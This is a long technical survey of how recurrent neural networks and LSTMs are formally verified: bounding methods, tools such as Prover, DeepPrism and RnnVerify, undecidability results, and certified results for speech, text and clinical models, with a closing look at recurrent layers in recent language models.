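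After the last step, the verifier substitutes the formulas into each other, working backwards, until the output depends only on the inputs. For local robustness it does this for the margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of a rival. If the margin is at least $\sum_i a_i x_i + b$ and no input entry can move by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value $x_{0,i}$, then

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \sum_i a_i x_{0,i} + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

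Suppose the lower formula is $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$, the original inputs are 0.3 and 0.4, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The margin is then at least 0.7 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.4, so the rival cannot win. The network is locally robust at that input if the calculation gives a positive number for every rival. If any of the numbers is negative, the result is "unknown".

Lin and colleagues report that Ko, Lyu and colleagues first applied linear bounds to RNNs in 2019, with a tool called POPQORN. In 2021, Du, Ji and colleagues presented Cert-RNN, which uses tangents to the sigmoid and tanh curves to enclose them more tightly. Both tools are sound but incomplete.

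### Fitting planes around an LSTM's gates

A verifier can enclose the graph of ReLU, sigmoid or tanh between two lines because each function takes one number. Each product in an LSTM's gates depends on two changing numbers, so its graph is a curved surface, which the verifier has to enclose between two planes.

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that these surfaces are neither convex nor concave, and that no formula gives the best planes. POPQORN searches for them by adjusting the planes gradually, which is slow and may not find the best ones. Ryou and colleagues' tool, Prover, picks sample points on the surface and uses linear programming, a fast standard method of optimisation, to find the plane that fits most closely beneath them. It then corrects the plane to account for the parts of the surface that the samples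 missed.

Take the product for the forget gate, $\sigma(x)\,y$, where $x$ is the gate's value before the sigmoid and $y$ is an entry of the old cell state. Let $x$ range from 0 to 2 and $y$ from −1 to 1, and suppose the only samples are the four corners:

| $x$ | $y$ | Surface $\sigma(x)\,y$ | Plane $-0.19x + 0.5y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
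| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

No plane that stays at or below the surface at all four corners has a smaller total gap than this one, but it isn't a valid lower limit everywhere. At $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, the surface is at −0.73 and the plane is above it, at −0.69. A verifier that used this plane could "prove" something false.

Prover therefore calculates the largest violation exactly. The violation can be largest only at a corner or where its slope is zero, and for these products Ryou and colleagues derive equations that give all such points. Here the worst point is at $x \approx 1.07$ on the edge $y = -1$, where the plane is too high by 0.041. Lowering the whole plane by that amount makes it valid everywhere. This correction makes the method sound whichever points the tool samples. More samples only make the fit tighter, and Prover normally uses 100.

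The plane that fits a single product best may not be best for the whole network. Prover therefore computes five valid planes for each side of each product, one from samples across the whole rectangle and four from samples in triangular parts of it. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so the tool can adjust the weights to raise the final margin. Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified LSTM cell that has one input and two outputs. To prove that the second output always exceeds the first, the tool needs a positive lower limit on the difference. The weighted averages raise this limit from −0.11, the result with the best individual planes, to 0.01, which is enough for the proof.

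Prover also handles the steps that turn a recording into the network's inputs, so its proofs can start from the sound wave. One of these steps squares numbers, and a later one takes logarithms, which exist only for positive numbers. For values between 0.5 and 3, the usual linear lower bound for $x^2$ is $3.5x - 3.06$, which is negative at 0.5. Prover instead uses a line close to $2x - 1$, which fits less tightly overall but stays just above zero.

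Lin and colleagues' tool, DeepPrism, improves the fit by choosing the upper and lower planes together. The two planes and the sides of the rectangle enclose a block, and DeepPrism chooses the planes to keep both the block's volume and its surface area small. The volume depends only on the distance between the planes at the centre, so different pairs of planes often tie on volume. In the forget-gate example, the plane $0.19x + 0.88y - 0.38$ also stays at or below the surface at all four corners and has the same height at the centre as the plane in the table. But it is steeper, which gives the block a larger surface area, so DeepPrism would choose the flatter plane. Lin and colleagues found by trial that weights of 0.674 on volume and 0.326 on surface area worked best. The weights affect how often proofs succeed, but not whether they are correct.

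### Splitting a range at zero

When linear bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 2. If it is between −1 and 0, the output is 0, and if it is between 0 and 2, the output equals the input. Neither case needs enclosing lines, so the slack of 0.67 disappears. If the property holds in both cases, it holds for the whole range.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, apply this idea to RNNs. In their illustration, the correct answer scores at least 0.18 and the strongest rival at most 0.21, so the rival might win and the first attempt fails. Two neurons have ranges that cross zero. One, at step 1, has a range from −0.04 to 0.09, and its lines are 0.028 apart. The other, at step 2, has a range from −0.02 to 0.05 and a gap of 0.014. The verifier splits the neuron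 at step 1, whose slack is larger and also passes through the recurrence, and then recalculates everything that follows:

| Case | Correct answer, at least | Strongest rival, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 | unknown |
| Neuron's input is 0 or more | 0.23 | 0.19 | proved |
| Neuron's input is 0 or less | 0.27 | 0.17 | proved |

Both cases pass, so the network is robust at this input and the second neuron can stay as it is.

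Each split can double the number of cases, and splitting 20 neurons could produce more than a million. Lin and Hong therefore rank the neurons whose ranges cross zero by how strongly each contributes to the correct answer's score. They keep the top five in their experiments and split the earliest of these first. A poor ranking can waste splits, but every case still has to pass, so it cannot cause a false proof.

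For sigmoid and tanh, splitting makes the enclosure tighter but not exact, and zero is not always the best place to split. Lin and Hong choose the point that leaves the smallest area between the enclosing lines, and they use this version for LSTMs. Their method is sound but incomplete, so an input may still be robust if the method runs out of splits without proving robustness.

### Networks that act over time

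The methods so far treat the inputs as given. When an RNN controls something, its outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a lander that fires an engine will next observe a different position. Hosseini and colleagues therefore verify the network together with a model of its surroundings. They state properties in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A property can require that a pole balanced on a moving cart always stays within a certain angle, or that a pendulum eventually swings upright.

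To prove that a property always holds, researchers look for a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can never leave. One way to find such a set is to begin with the starting states and keep adding the states reachable in one more step until nothing new appears. Another is to begin with every conceivable state and apply the update repeatedly, which may shrink the set until all the remaining states satisfy the property. For one RNN with two layers of 16 neurons, this proved within 12 seconds that the pole stays balanced forever. Unrolling cannot prove this, because it covers only a fixed number of steps.

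To disprove that something eventually happens, the tool looks for a *lasso*, a path that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal. If the pendulum and the network's memory both return to exactly the same state, and the pendulum has not been upright in between, the system can repeat the loop forever. The tool cannot use over-approximation to find a lasso, because two approximate sets of states may overlap even if no real path returns to an earlier state.

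These proofs depend on the model of the surroundings. The motion of a pole or pendulum involves sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues approximated with straight-line segments so their solver could handle them. A proof about the simplified motion does not automatically apply to the original simulation, let alone to a physical cart.

### Sensitivity limits, automata and sampling

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. A *Lipschitz constant* limits how sensitive the network is at every input. It is a number $L$ for which

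$$\|N(x') - N(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x',$$

where the bars measure the overall size of a difference. If $L$ is 2 and the total error in the sensor readings is at most 0.05, the output is off by at most 0.1.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) calculate such a number by unrolling the RNN. Because the slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, they can turn the search for $L$ into an optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. They also allow for errors in the initial hidden state, which matter when a control program restarts the network often.

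For an RNN that predicts the levels in a system of tanks, the proved upper limit on sensitivity was about 1% above the greatest sensitivity found by searching on short sequences, and about 30% above it on longer ones. The true maximum lies between the proved limit and the search result, so the 30% gap may arise partly because the limit is too high and partly because the search missed greater sensitivity.

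For some RNNs, no single limit on how much a small difference in the state can grow holds for every sequence length. If the update is $h_t = 1.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, a difference of 0.01 in the initial state grows to about 138 after 100 steps. With a factor of 0.9 instead of 1.1, the difference shrinks almost to zero. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore train their networks under a constraint that keeps them stable.

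Other methods replace the network with something simpler. Lin and colleagues mention tools that extract an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. An automaton is easier to verify than an RNN, but the result applies to the RNN only if the two agree on every relevant sequence. Ryou and colleagues cite a related method that learns an automaton by statistical sampling, but point out that it cannot give a deterministic guarantee.

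Sampling can still support a weaker claim. If 1,000 randomly chosen sequences all satisfy a property, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of sequences from the same source violate it. That may be enough for random noise, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for sequences that violate the property.

### Questions that no algorithm can always settle

Verification is undecidable for sequences of unlimited length, so no verifier can be both sound and complete for all RNNs. Bollig builds an RNN that simulates a probabilistic automaton, which takes letters as inputs.

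Suppose the automaton has two states, P and Q, and starts in P. From either state, the letter $a$ sends it to P with probability 1/3 and to Q with probability 2/3. The letter $b$ makes it switch states. The RNN's hidden state can hold the probability of the automaton being in each state, and multiplying by a matrix gives the probabilities after the next letter. But each letter needs its own matrix, while an RNN applies the same weights to its hidden state at every step.

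Bollig's solution is to divide each state according to the letter that led to it, which gives P$_a$, Q$_a$, P$_b$ and Q$_b$. A single matrix then computes the new probabilities as if both letters had arrived. The network subtracts 1 from the entries for the letter that did not arrive. A probability is never more than 1, so those entries become zero or negative and ReLU sets them to zero. For the sequence $a$, $b$, with the entries in the order P$_a$, Q$_a$, P$_b$, Q$_b$:

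| Letter | After the matrix | After subtracting 1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| $a$ | 1/3, 2/3, 0, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, −1, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0, 0 |
| $b$ | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | −2/3, −1/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

After the second letter, the probability of being in P is 2/3, as in the automaton. The output layer subtracts a threshold $\theta$ from this probability and applies the sigmoid, so the output reaches one half exactly when the probability reaches $\theta$.

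An algorithm that settled the question for every RNN would therefore also settle it for every automaton. The proof that no algorithm can do this for automata relies on Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. In that problem, each letter stands for a pair of strings of zeros and ones, and the task is to find a sequence of letters for which joining the first strings of each pair gives the same result as joining the second strings.

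The theorem still allows proofs about particular networks, such as proofs that the network that halves its memory stays at or below 6 forever and that the pole on the cart stays balanced forever. But any sound tool will run forever or stop without an answer on some combinations of RNN and property.

For networks with sigmoid and tanh, the question may be undecidable even when the number of steps is limited. Bollig shows that deciding every statement in a general specification language for such networks is equivalent to a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski, about formulas that combine addition, multiplication and exponentials of real numbers. No one knows whether any algorithm can solve that problem. Prover and DeepPrism can still handle LSTMs because they are allowed to return "unknown".

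## What has been proved about networks in these uses?

Researchers have proved local robustness for small recurrent networks that choose among 20 speakers, recognise single spoken words or judge whether a film review is favourable. For translation, they have looked at the length of the output but not at whether the translation is correct. There appears to be no published proof about a recurrent network that makes clinical predictions.

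### Telling 20 speakers apart

Jacoby and colleagues trained six plain RNNs to recognise 20 speakers from VCTK, a public collection of recorded English speech. Each network takes in 40 numbers per time step and has one or two small recurrent layers followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons each, for a total of about 220 neurons. The researchers ran their tool, RnnVerify, on 25 inputs per network at every length from 2 to 20 steps, or 2,850 queries in all. It proved 1,919 (67%) and could not settle the other 931.

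The number of proofs depended heavily on the network. The middle columns show how many of the 25 inputs the tool proved at a given length:

| Neurons in recurrent layers | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 of 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 of 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 of 475 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 of 475 |
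| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 of 475 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 of 475 |

Half of all the proofs come from the first two networks. With eight neurons in one layer, the tool succeeded on 5 of the 25 inputs at three steps and on only 2 at four or more steps. It did better when the eight neurons were split between two layers, probably because it has to find limits for all the neurons in a layer together.

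RnnVerify answered half of the queries in less than 5.4 seconds, and the slowest took 95 minutes. The researchers also compared it with an unrolling tool on a seventh, smaller network. For a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. At Google's rate of one frame every 10 milliseconds, 180 steps would be 1.8 seconds of speech, so the method can handle realistic lengths if the network is small enough.

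However, the inputs were random vectors rather than speech, and each stayed the same for the whole sequence, whereas the sound of a voice changes from frame to frame. The perturbation radius of 0.01 was also arbitrary, as Jacoby and colleagues acknowledge, so a proof does not correspond to any particular amount of noise or tampering.

Each query also compared only the two speakers with the highest scores. Suppose a network gives Ana 5.0, Ben 4.6 and Carla 4.5. A proof that no small change to the input lets Ben overtake Ana does not rule out a small change that raises Carla's score to 5.2. Full local robustness would require comparing Ana with all 19 other speakers, so the 67% refers to a weaker property.

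The largest of the six verified networks has about 5,400 weights, calculated from its layer sizes. Google's speaker recogniser for unscripted speech has about 4.7 million, almost 900 times as many. It also has a different task, comparing a voice with a stored voiceprint rather than choosing from a fixed list of speakers. None of the 2,850 queries checks that slight changes to an impostor's recording cannot raise its score above the threshold, which is the property a bank would want.

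### Recognising one spoken word

The proofs about speech recognition are closer to real use. Ryou and colleagues verified an LSTM trained on Google Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings that each contain one of 35 words. The network has two LSTM layers of 50 units and recognises 80% of the words. The proofs start from the sound wave and compare the correct word with all 34 others.

They express the perturbation radius in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording:

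$$\text{level} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\text{largest change to a sample}}{\text{largest sample in the recording}}$$

At −80 dB, the largest change is 1/10,000 of the recording's peak, and at −100 dB it is 1/100,000. Lin and colleagues used the same measure to test their verifier, DeepPrism. Its basic version encloses each gate product between one pair of planes. A slower version divides the area under each surface into 16 rectangles, fits planes to each and combines them. The table shows the certified share for each version:

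| Largest change | Basic version | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| −100 dB | 46% | 67% |
| −95 dB | 29% | 52% |
| −90 dB | 14% | 30% |
| −85 dB | 8% | 23% |
| −80 dB | 3% | 6% |

The basic version took about 15 seconds per word, and the slower one took 8 to 11 minutes. Both were tested on samples of 100 words, so differences of a few points mean little.

A listener would not hear any of these changes. Ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels louder than the quietest audible sound, so a change 80 decibels below the peak of a spoken word is effectively silent. The smallest changes are also too small for an ordinary 16-bit sound file, which stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 and so cannot record a change of less than 1. At −100 dB, the permitted change is at most a third of that, so an attacker who had to save the altered recording in this format could not make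 any change within the radius.

Proofs at −100 dB show how precise the verifier is but give users almost no protection. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output sentences of their choice by adding changes 31 dB quieter than the recordings. Those changes had about 280 times the amplitude of the changes allowed at −80 dB, where DeepPrism could certify only a few words in a hundred.

The certified share also excludes words that the network gets wrong. Ryou and colleagues' tool, Prover, certified 46% of the correctly recognised words at −100 dB with its more precise method. Since the network recognises 80% of words, only about 37% of all words would be both correctly recognised and certified.

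Results were much better for spoken digits. On a collection with six speakers, DeepPrism's basic version certified 72% of recordings at −80 dB, and the slower version certified 85%. One reason is that the verifier has to rule out only nine wrong answers for each digit. The results also depend on how the verifier handles the steps before the network. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the linear bounds for these steps with simple ranges, the certified share for digits at −80 dB fell from 70% to 20%.

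The network gives a single answer for each input in Lin and colleagues' film-review tests and Ryou and colleagues' speech tests, but a recogniser that transcribes sentences gives many. For a CTC system that takes the most likely symbol at every frame, a verifier could check that no permitted change to the input alters any of those symbols. With 28 symbols and 50 frames per second, it would have to prove 27 × 50 = 1,350 comparisons for each second of sound. This would guarantee the same text only if the system doesn't also use a language model to choose between possible transcripts.

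### Larger networks and longer sequences

Ryou and colleagues also verified an LSTM with four layers of 256 units, which uses a phone's motion sensors to identify which of six activities a person is doing. It has roughly 2 million weights, about ten times as many as the version of Google's speaker recogniser that works on "OK Google". The number of weights alone therefore does not make that version impossible to verify.

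The number of time steps may be a bigger obstacle. In another experiment, Ryou and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into strips and fed the strips to LSTMs one after another. With the same perturbation radius throughout, they obtained these results:

| Units in the LSTM layer | Strips per image | Certified share |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 91% |
| 128 | 4 | 95% |
| 32 | 7 | 63% |

Making the network four times as wide did not lower the result, but going from four steps to seven lowered it by 28 percentage points. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepPrism. Each extra step adds slack that later steps can amplify. The motion-sensor network receives at most six seconds of data in half-second windows, so it needs about 12 steps if the windows do not overlap. A spoken phrase lasting 0.8 seconds would take 80 steps at Google's frame rate.

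The single-word network has about 43,000 weights. The LSTM in NVIDIA's Parakeet, a small part of that model, has about 6.6 million, and Google's 2018 speech recogniser for phones has about 120 million, judging by its size in storage.

Lin and Hong tested their 2026 verifier on images and on the pen strokes of handwritten digits. Their results show that splitting ranges at zero can help, but do not cover speech, text or medicine.

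### Changing the words of a film review

Lin and colleagues also verified an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. This is not translation or summarisation, but the network does read text. It represents each word as a vector from GloVe, a method that gives words with similar uses similar vectors. The property allows every entry of these vectors to change by up to ε:

| ε | Basic version | 16 rectangles |
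|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 95% |
| 0.07 | 59% | 88% |
| 0.09 | 28% | 69% |
| 0.11 | 16% | 54% |
| 0.13 | 12% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 2% | 4% |

These figures are hard to interpret in practical terms because people edit words, and most small changes to a word's vector do not produce the vector of another word. Lin and colleagues argue that the property still makes sense because words with similar meanings have similar vectors. But a proof covers a synonym only if every entry of its vector is within ε of the matching entry for the original word. Suppose the vector for "good" is (0.20, −0.41, 0.33) and the vector for "decent" is (0.24, −0.38, 0.52). The first two entries are close, but the third differs by 0.19, so even a proof at ε = 0.15 would not cover replacing one word with the other. Real word vectors have many more entries, and a large difference in any of them would exclude a synonym.

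A property can instead list the permitted edits, as in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Robin Jia and colleagues, 2019). If each word of a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, the sentence has 6²⁰ possible versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. The verifier finds the range of each vector entry over the permitted words and carries these ranges through the network, so it doesn't have to try every version.

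Simple ranges quickly become too loose, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks, which included LSTMs, to give the right answer in spite of them. On film reviews, their best network was right 75% of the time when an attack chose the word substitutions, compared with 8% for ordinary training. However, if the list of allowed substitutions wrongly treats two words as interchangeable, the guarantee requires the network to ignore a difference that matters.

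*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni, 2021) extended this approach. A user writes the permitted edits as rules, such as "replace up to two words with synonyms and duplicate one word". Many edited versions start with the same words, so the verifier can process them together. At each position, it encloses the hidden states of all versions that have used the same edits so far. It can therefore verify an LSTM against far more edited sentences than anyone could test.

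Work on text has concentrated on film reviews, where an error does little harm. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set, safeNLP, designed to address this. One of its two networks classifies medical questions so that a chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. For each question, the designers generated versions with the same meaning, converted them into vectors of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing them. A verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box the same way.

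These classifiers are not recurrent and have only about 4,000 weights. The proof does not cover the large transformer that produces the vectors. A patient could also phrase the question so that its vector falls outside the box.

### What can be stated about a translation or summary?

A limit on output length is easy to specify. For a chosen set of inputs, the decoder must produce its end marker within $K$ words. This property fits the form of query that verifiers use because it forbids any sequence of more than $K$ words.

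In *Knowing When to Stop* (2019), Chenglong Wang and colleagues searched for inputs that make translation and image-captioning models produce overly long outputs, and found some outputs up to 50 times as long as the input. They also developed a method that can prove that a given model's output stays below a certain length for a given set of inputs.

Such a proof could help where a long output would waste computing time or cause another program to fail. But an engineer can also guarantee the limit with a line of code that stops the decoder after $K$ words. The proof adds something only if it shows that the network finishes by itself, because the line of code may cut a sentence short.

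Correct length is weak evidence of correct content. The Armenian translation that turned ibuprofen into an "anti-tank missile" could easily have passed a length check. Some checks on content can be stated exactly, such as requiring every number in a set of discharge instructions to appear in the translation. This would catch a missing dose, but it would wrongly reject "twelve" as a translation of "12" unless the rule allowed numbers written as words. It would also miss the loss of "not" in "do not take more than one tablet a day".

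Faithfulness still has no mathematical definition, but a second network could act as a judge and score each summary, and the property could require every score to be high enough. This property could be written in the format that the verification competition introduced in 2026, which allows properties that involve several networks. However, the proof would only show that the judge gives the summaries high enough scores, and the best judge in Maynez and colleagues' study agreed only moderately with human annotators. The verifier would also have to analyse two large networks instead of one.

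### Clinical predictions

Medicine offers properties that are both precise and useful. A hospital might require that a patient's estimated risk of kidney injury never falls when creatinine rises and everything else stays the same. If $r$ is the estimated risk, then

$$r(x') \ge r(x) \quad \text{whenever } x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ only in having higher creatinine.}$$

This property is called *monotonicity*. It is appropriate for creatinine but would be wrong for sodium, because both high and low sodium levels can be dangerous. Requiring the risk to stay between 0 and 1 would add little, because the sigmoid function at the end of such a network already ensures this.

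The nearest work concerns diabetes, where researchers build models that predict blood glucose, partly so that automated pumps can deliver the right amount of insulin. *Prediction-Coherent LSTM-based Recurrent Neural Network for Safer Glucose Predictions in Diabetic People* (2020) describes a recurrent model designed to make steadier predictions, because neural networks' predictions often fluctuate. The paper assesses safety with an error grid, a standard method that rates how serious each wrong prediction would be for a patient. This tests the model on recorded data and gives no guarantee about new inputs.

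*Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022) examines the rule that more insulin should lower predicted glucose, which could matter to a patient's safety. The model takes the last ten values of glucose, insulin and meals from a simulated patient and predicts glucose five steps ahead. When the researchers increased the insulin values in test cases, ordinary networks broke the rule by a large margin, predicting higher glucose. Networks built to respect the rule broke it only very slightly.

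A network can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose if insulin and high glucose often occur together in its training data. A pump that relied on such a prediction might give more insulin to a patient whose glucose was already low. A proof could therefore be valuable, but the published check covers only the test cases, and the model works from a fixed window of values.

Engineers can also build monotonicity into a network. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) does this by squaring the weights. A weight of −0.5 becomes 0.25, so a higher input can never reduce a weighted sum, and the layers that follow preserve the order. This ensures that the estimated probability that an event has happened never falls over time, so no verifier is needed to check that property afterwards.

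The same trick would work for a plain RNN with an increasing activation function such as ReLU, since every step would preserve the order. It fails for an LSTM because of the gates. If an entry of the cell state is −1 and a higher input raises the forget gate from 0.5 to 0.9, the old content that is kept changes from −0.5 to −0.9, so the state falls although the input rose.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) gives a way to prove or disprove that a network without this structure is monotonic over all inputs. It works for piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations. During training, the researchers increase a penalty for violating monotonicity until the network passes the check. One could apply this method to an unrolled RNN with ReLU, but not directly to an LSTM, because its gates use curved activation functions.

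Another useful property is stability, which means that a limited input always leads to a limited output. In *Learning Deep Input-Output Stable Dynamics* (2022), a plain network learned to simulate how glucose and insulin respond to meals, but its output quickly diverged when it received an unexpectedly large input. The researchers' alternative network is stable by design. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) gives a condition on an LSTM's weights that guarantees a similar kind of stability, along with limits on the output that hold with a chosen level of confidence. Its test case was a chemical process, but a glucose predictor could use the same condition.

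Two other projects deal with the treatment system around a model. One of them, *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020), checks whether glucose stays below an upper limit throughout the day in a simulated adolescent who eats two to five meals. Its results hold with 95% confidence, which is weaker than a formal proof.

*GlucOS* (2024) contains formal proofs, but they concern ordinary code for delivering insulin. To account for sensor errors, the proofs represent the patient's actual glucose level, which the software can't measure exactly, as a variable that exists only in the proof. The researchers wrote the proofs in a language called Dafny and then copied the changes back into the working program by hand, which could have introduced mistakes.

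None of these projects proves anything about a trained recurrent network that makes clinical predictions. The LSTM that Sun and colleagues attacked, which predicts death in intensive care, runs for more steps than the motion-sensor network that Prover handled but is much smaller, so size does not explain the lack of proofs. Someone could try to verify this LSTM with existing tools, using the known errors of laboratory tests as the permitted changes to its inputs.

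### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers on a shared set of problems in a yearly competition. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 problems. None of the benchmarks with a stated architecture uses a recurrent network. A few benchmarks, including smart_turn_multimodal_2026, have no description yet and could contain recurrent networks.

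Recurrent networks are absent partly because the competition relies on researchers to propose problems, and apparently none proposed a recurrent one. Three of the tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, support recurrent networks, according to their developers. Even a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins uses convolutional networks, although they predict how long an aircraft part will last from a series of sensor readings. The benchmark's properties include monotonicity, so verifiers already handle for aircraft parts the kind of rule that a hospital might want for creatinine.

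Verification of other networks has progressed considerably. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. The largest network there, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, although some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with an AI coding assistant. If new verifiers are this quick to build, publishing a shared set of recurrent speech or clinical networks might soon lead to tools that can verify them.

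The competition also shows that a verifier's answer can be wrong even if its method is sound. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main part, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Programming mistakes and rounding can cause such errors. Jacoby and colleagues noticed the effects of rounding in their speaker tests, where they obtained 24 proofs for one network at six steps but 25 at seven, although longer sequences are normally harder to verify. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

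## Do these uses need proof, or are testing and human review enough?

Written out in full, the argument that Jacoby and colleagues make for verification has five premises:

1. Errors in these uses are costly.
2. There are too many possible inputs to try them all.
3. Tests therefore cover only a sample.
4. Someone can state the harm as a property.
5. A verifier can handle the network.

The first three hold for most of these uses, but they show only that testing leaves some risk. They are equally true of surgeons and lorry drivers, and nobody tries to prove a surgeon correct. A proof helps only where someone can also state the harm precisely and run a verifier on the network:

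| Use | Where errors are costly | Harm that a property can describe | Can a verifier handle the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | dictated doses, court records | altered recordings | only networks for single words |
| Speaker recognition | bank logins | altered recordings, but not cloned voices | only small networks so far |
| Translation | hospital instructions | effects of misspellings, missing numbers | no, most of the model is a transformer |
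| Summarisation | radiology reports | very little | no proofs so far |
| Clinical prediction | missed kidney injuries | effects of measurement errors, risk that falls as creatinine rises | probably, if the network is small |
| Speech prostheses | consent to treatment | effects of electrode noise | perhaps the RNN, but not the language models |

Clinical prediction comes closest to satisfying all five premises. Translation and summarisation are furthest away, because faithfulness to the source has no mathematical definition.

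Engineers can sometimes keep the number of possible inputs small enough for people to check every one. If a hospital builds its discharge instructions from 300 standard sentences, translators can check all 3,000 translations into ten languages before patients receive any of them. This method doesn't work for speech, because even a fixed list of commands sounds different from every speaker.

### What testing can establish

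If a system fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that it passes all $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$, at the same confidence. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%.

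Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how often people use the system. The emergency instructions that Khoong and colleagues studied had about 6.5 sentences per patient. A hospital that sends 50 patients home a day would translate about 325 sentences a day, and at a rate of 0.1% it would hand out a harmful one about every three days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 sentences without a failure. At a minute per sentence, a translator would need 5,000 hours to check them.

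The trials also have to be independent. Koenecke and colleagues' 2,141 snippets of Black speakers came from only 73 people. Snippets from one person share an accent and often a microphone, so the set provides less information than 2,141 snippets from different people would.

A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. A sample of 3,000 patients with the same share of women as DeepMind's kidney data would include about 191 women. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for women would be 1.6%, sixteen times the limit for the whole sample.

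These percentages apply to inputs like those in the trials, not to inputs an attacker chooses. If one of the 1.1 trillion extreme combinations for a single time step made a speaker recogniser fail, 3,000 random trials would have about a 3 in a billion chance of finding it. An attacker would search for it directly.

### Recurrent layers in language models

An obvious objection is that transformers have replaced RNNs, so there is little left to verify. But LSTMs and similar units remain in NVIDIA's Parakeet, pyannote and Firefox, and recurrence has also returned in large language models. In November 2025 the most capable models with downloadable weights were still standard transformers, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*. A year later, several leading models combined attention layers with a larger number of recurrent ones. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture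 Gallery*, *Hybrid attention* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE*, gives these counts:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 | 11 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 0 | 78 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0 | 72 |

Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model with downloadable weights in early December 2026. It is a general-purpose model with recurrent layers, so anyone who uses it to translate or summarise is using those layers.

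Nemotron's recurrent layers are of a type called Mamba-2, a *state-space model*. Its basic update is

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where the network computes $a_t$ and $u_t$ from the layer's recent inputs. In an LSTM the gates also depend on the previous hidden state. Without that dependence, the network can process all positions of a known text in parallel during training, which removes one of the main disadvantages of older RNNs.

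Kimi and Qwen use a different update, the *delta rule*. The state is a matrix $S$ that stores values under keys, and for a key $k_t$ of length 1 and a new value $v_t$ the basic form is

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ controls how fast old content fades, and $\beta_t$ controls how far the stored value moves towards the new one. For example, if the memory holds 5 under a key, the new value is 9, $\alpha_t$ is 1 and $\beta_t$ is 0.5, the stored value becomes 7.

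A fixed-size state cannot store every earlier word separately, so these models keep some attention layers to look words up. These models save storage. For a text of about a million tokens (words or fragments of words), Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 35 GB for keys and values, and Tencent Hy4 needs about 100 GB. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra produces long outputs 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5. But the models differ in many other ways, so the recurrent layers may account for only part of the difference.

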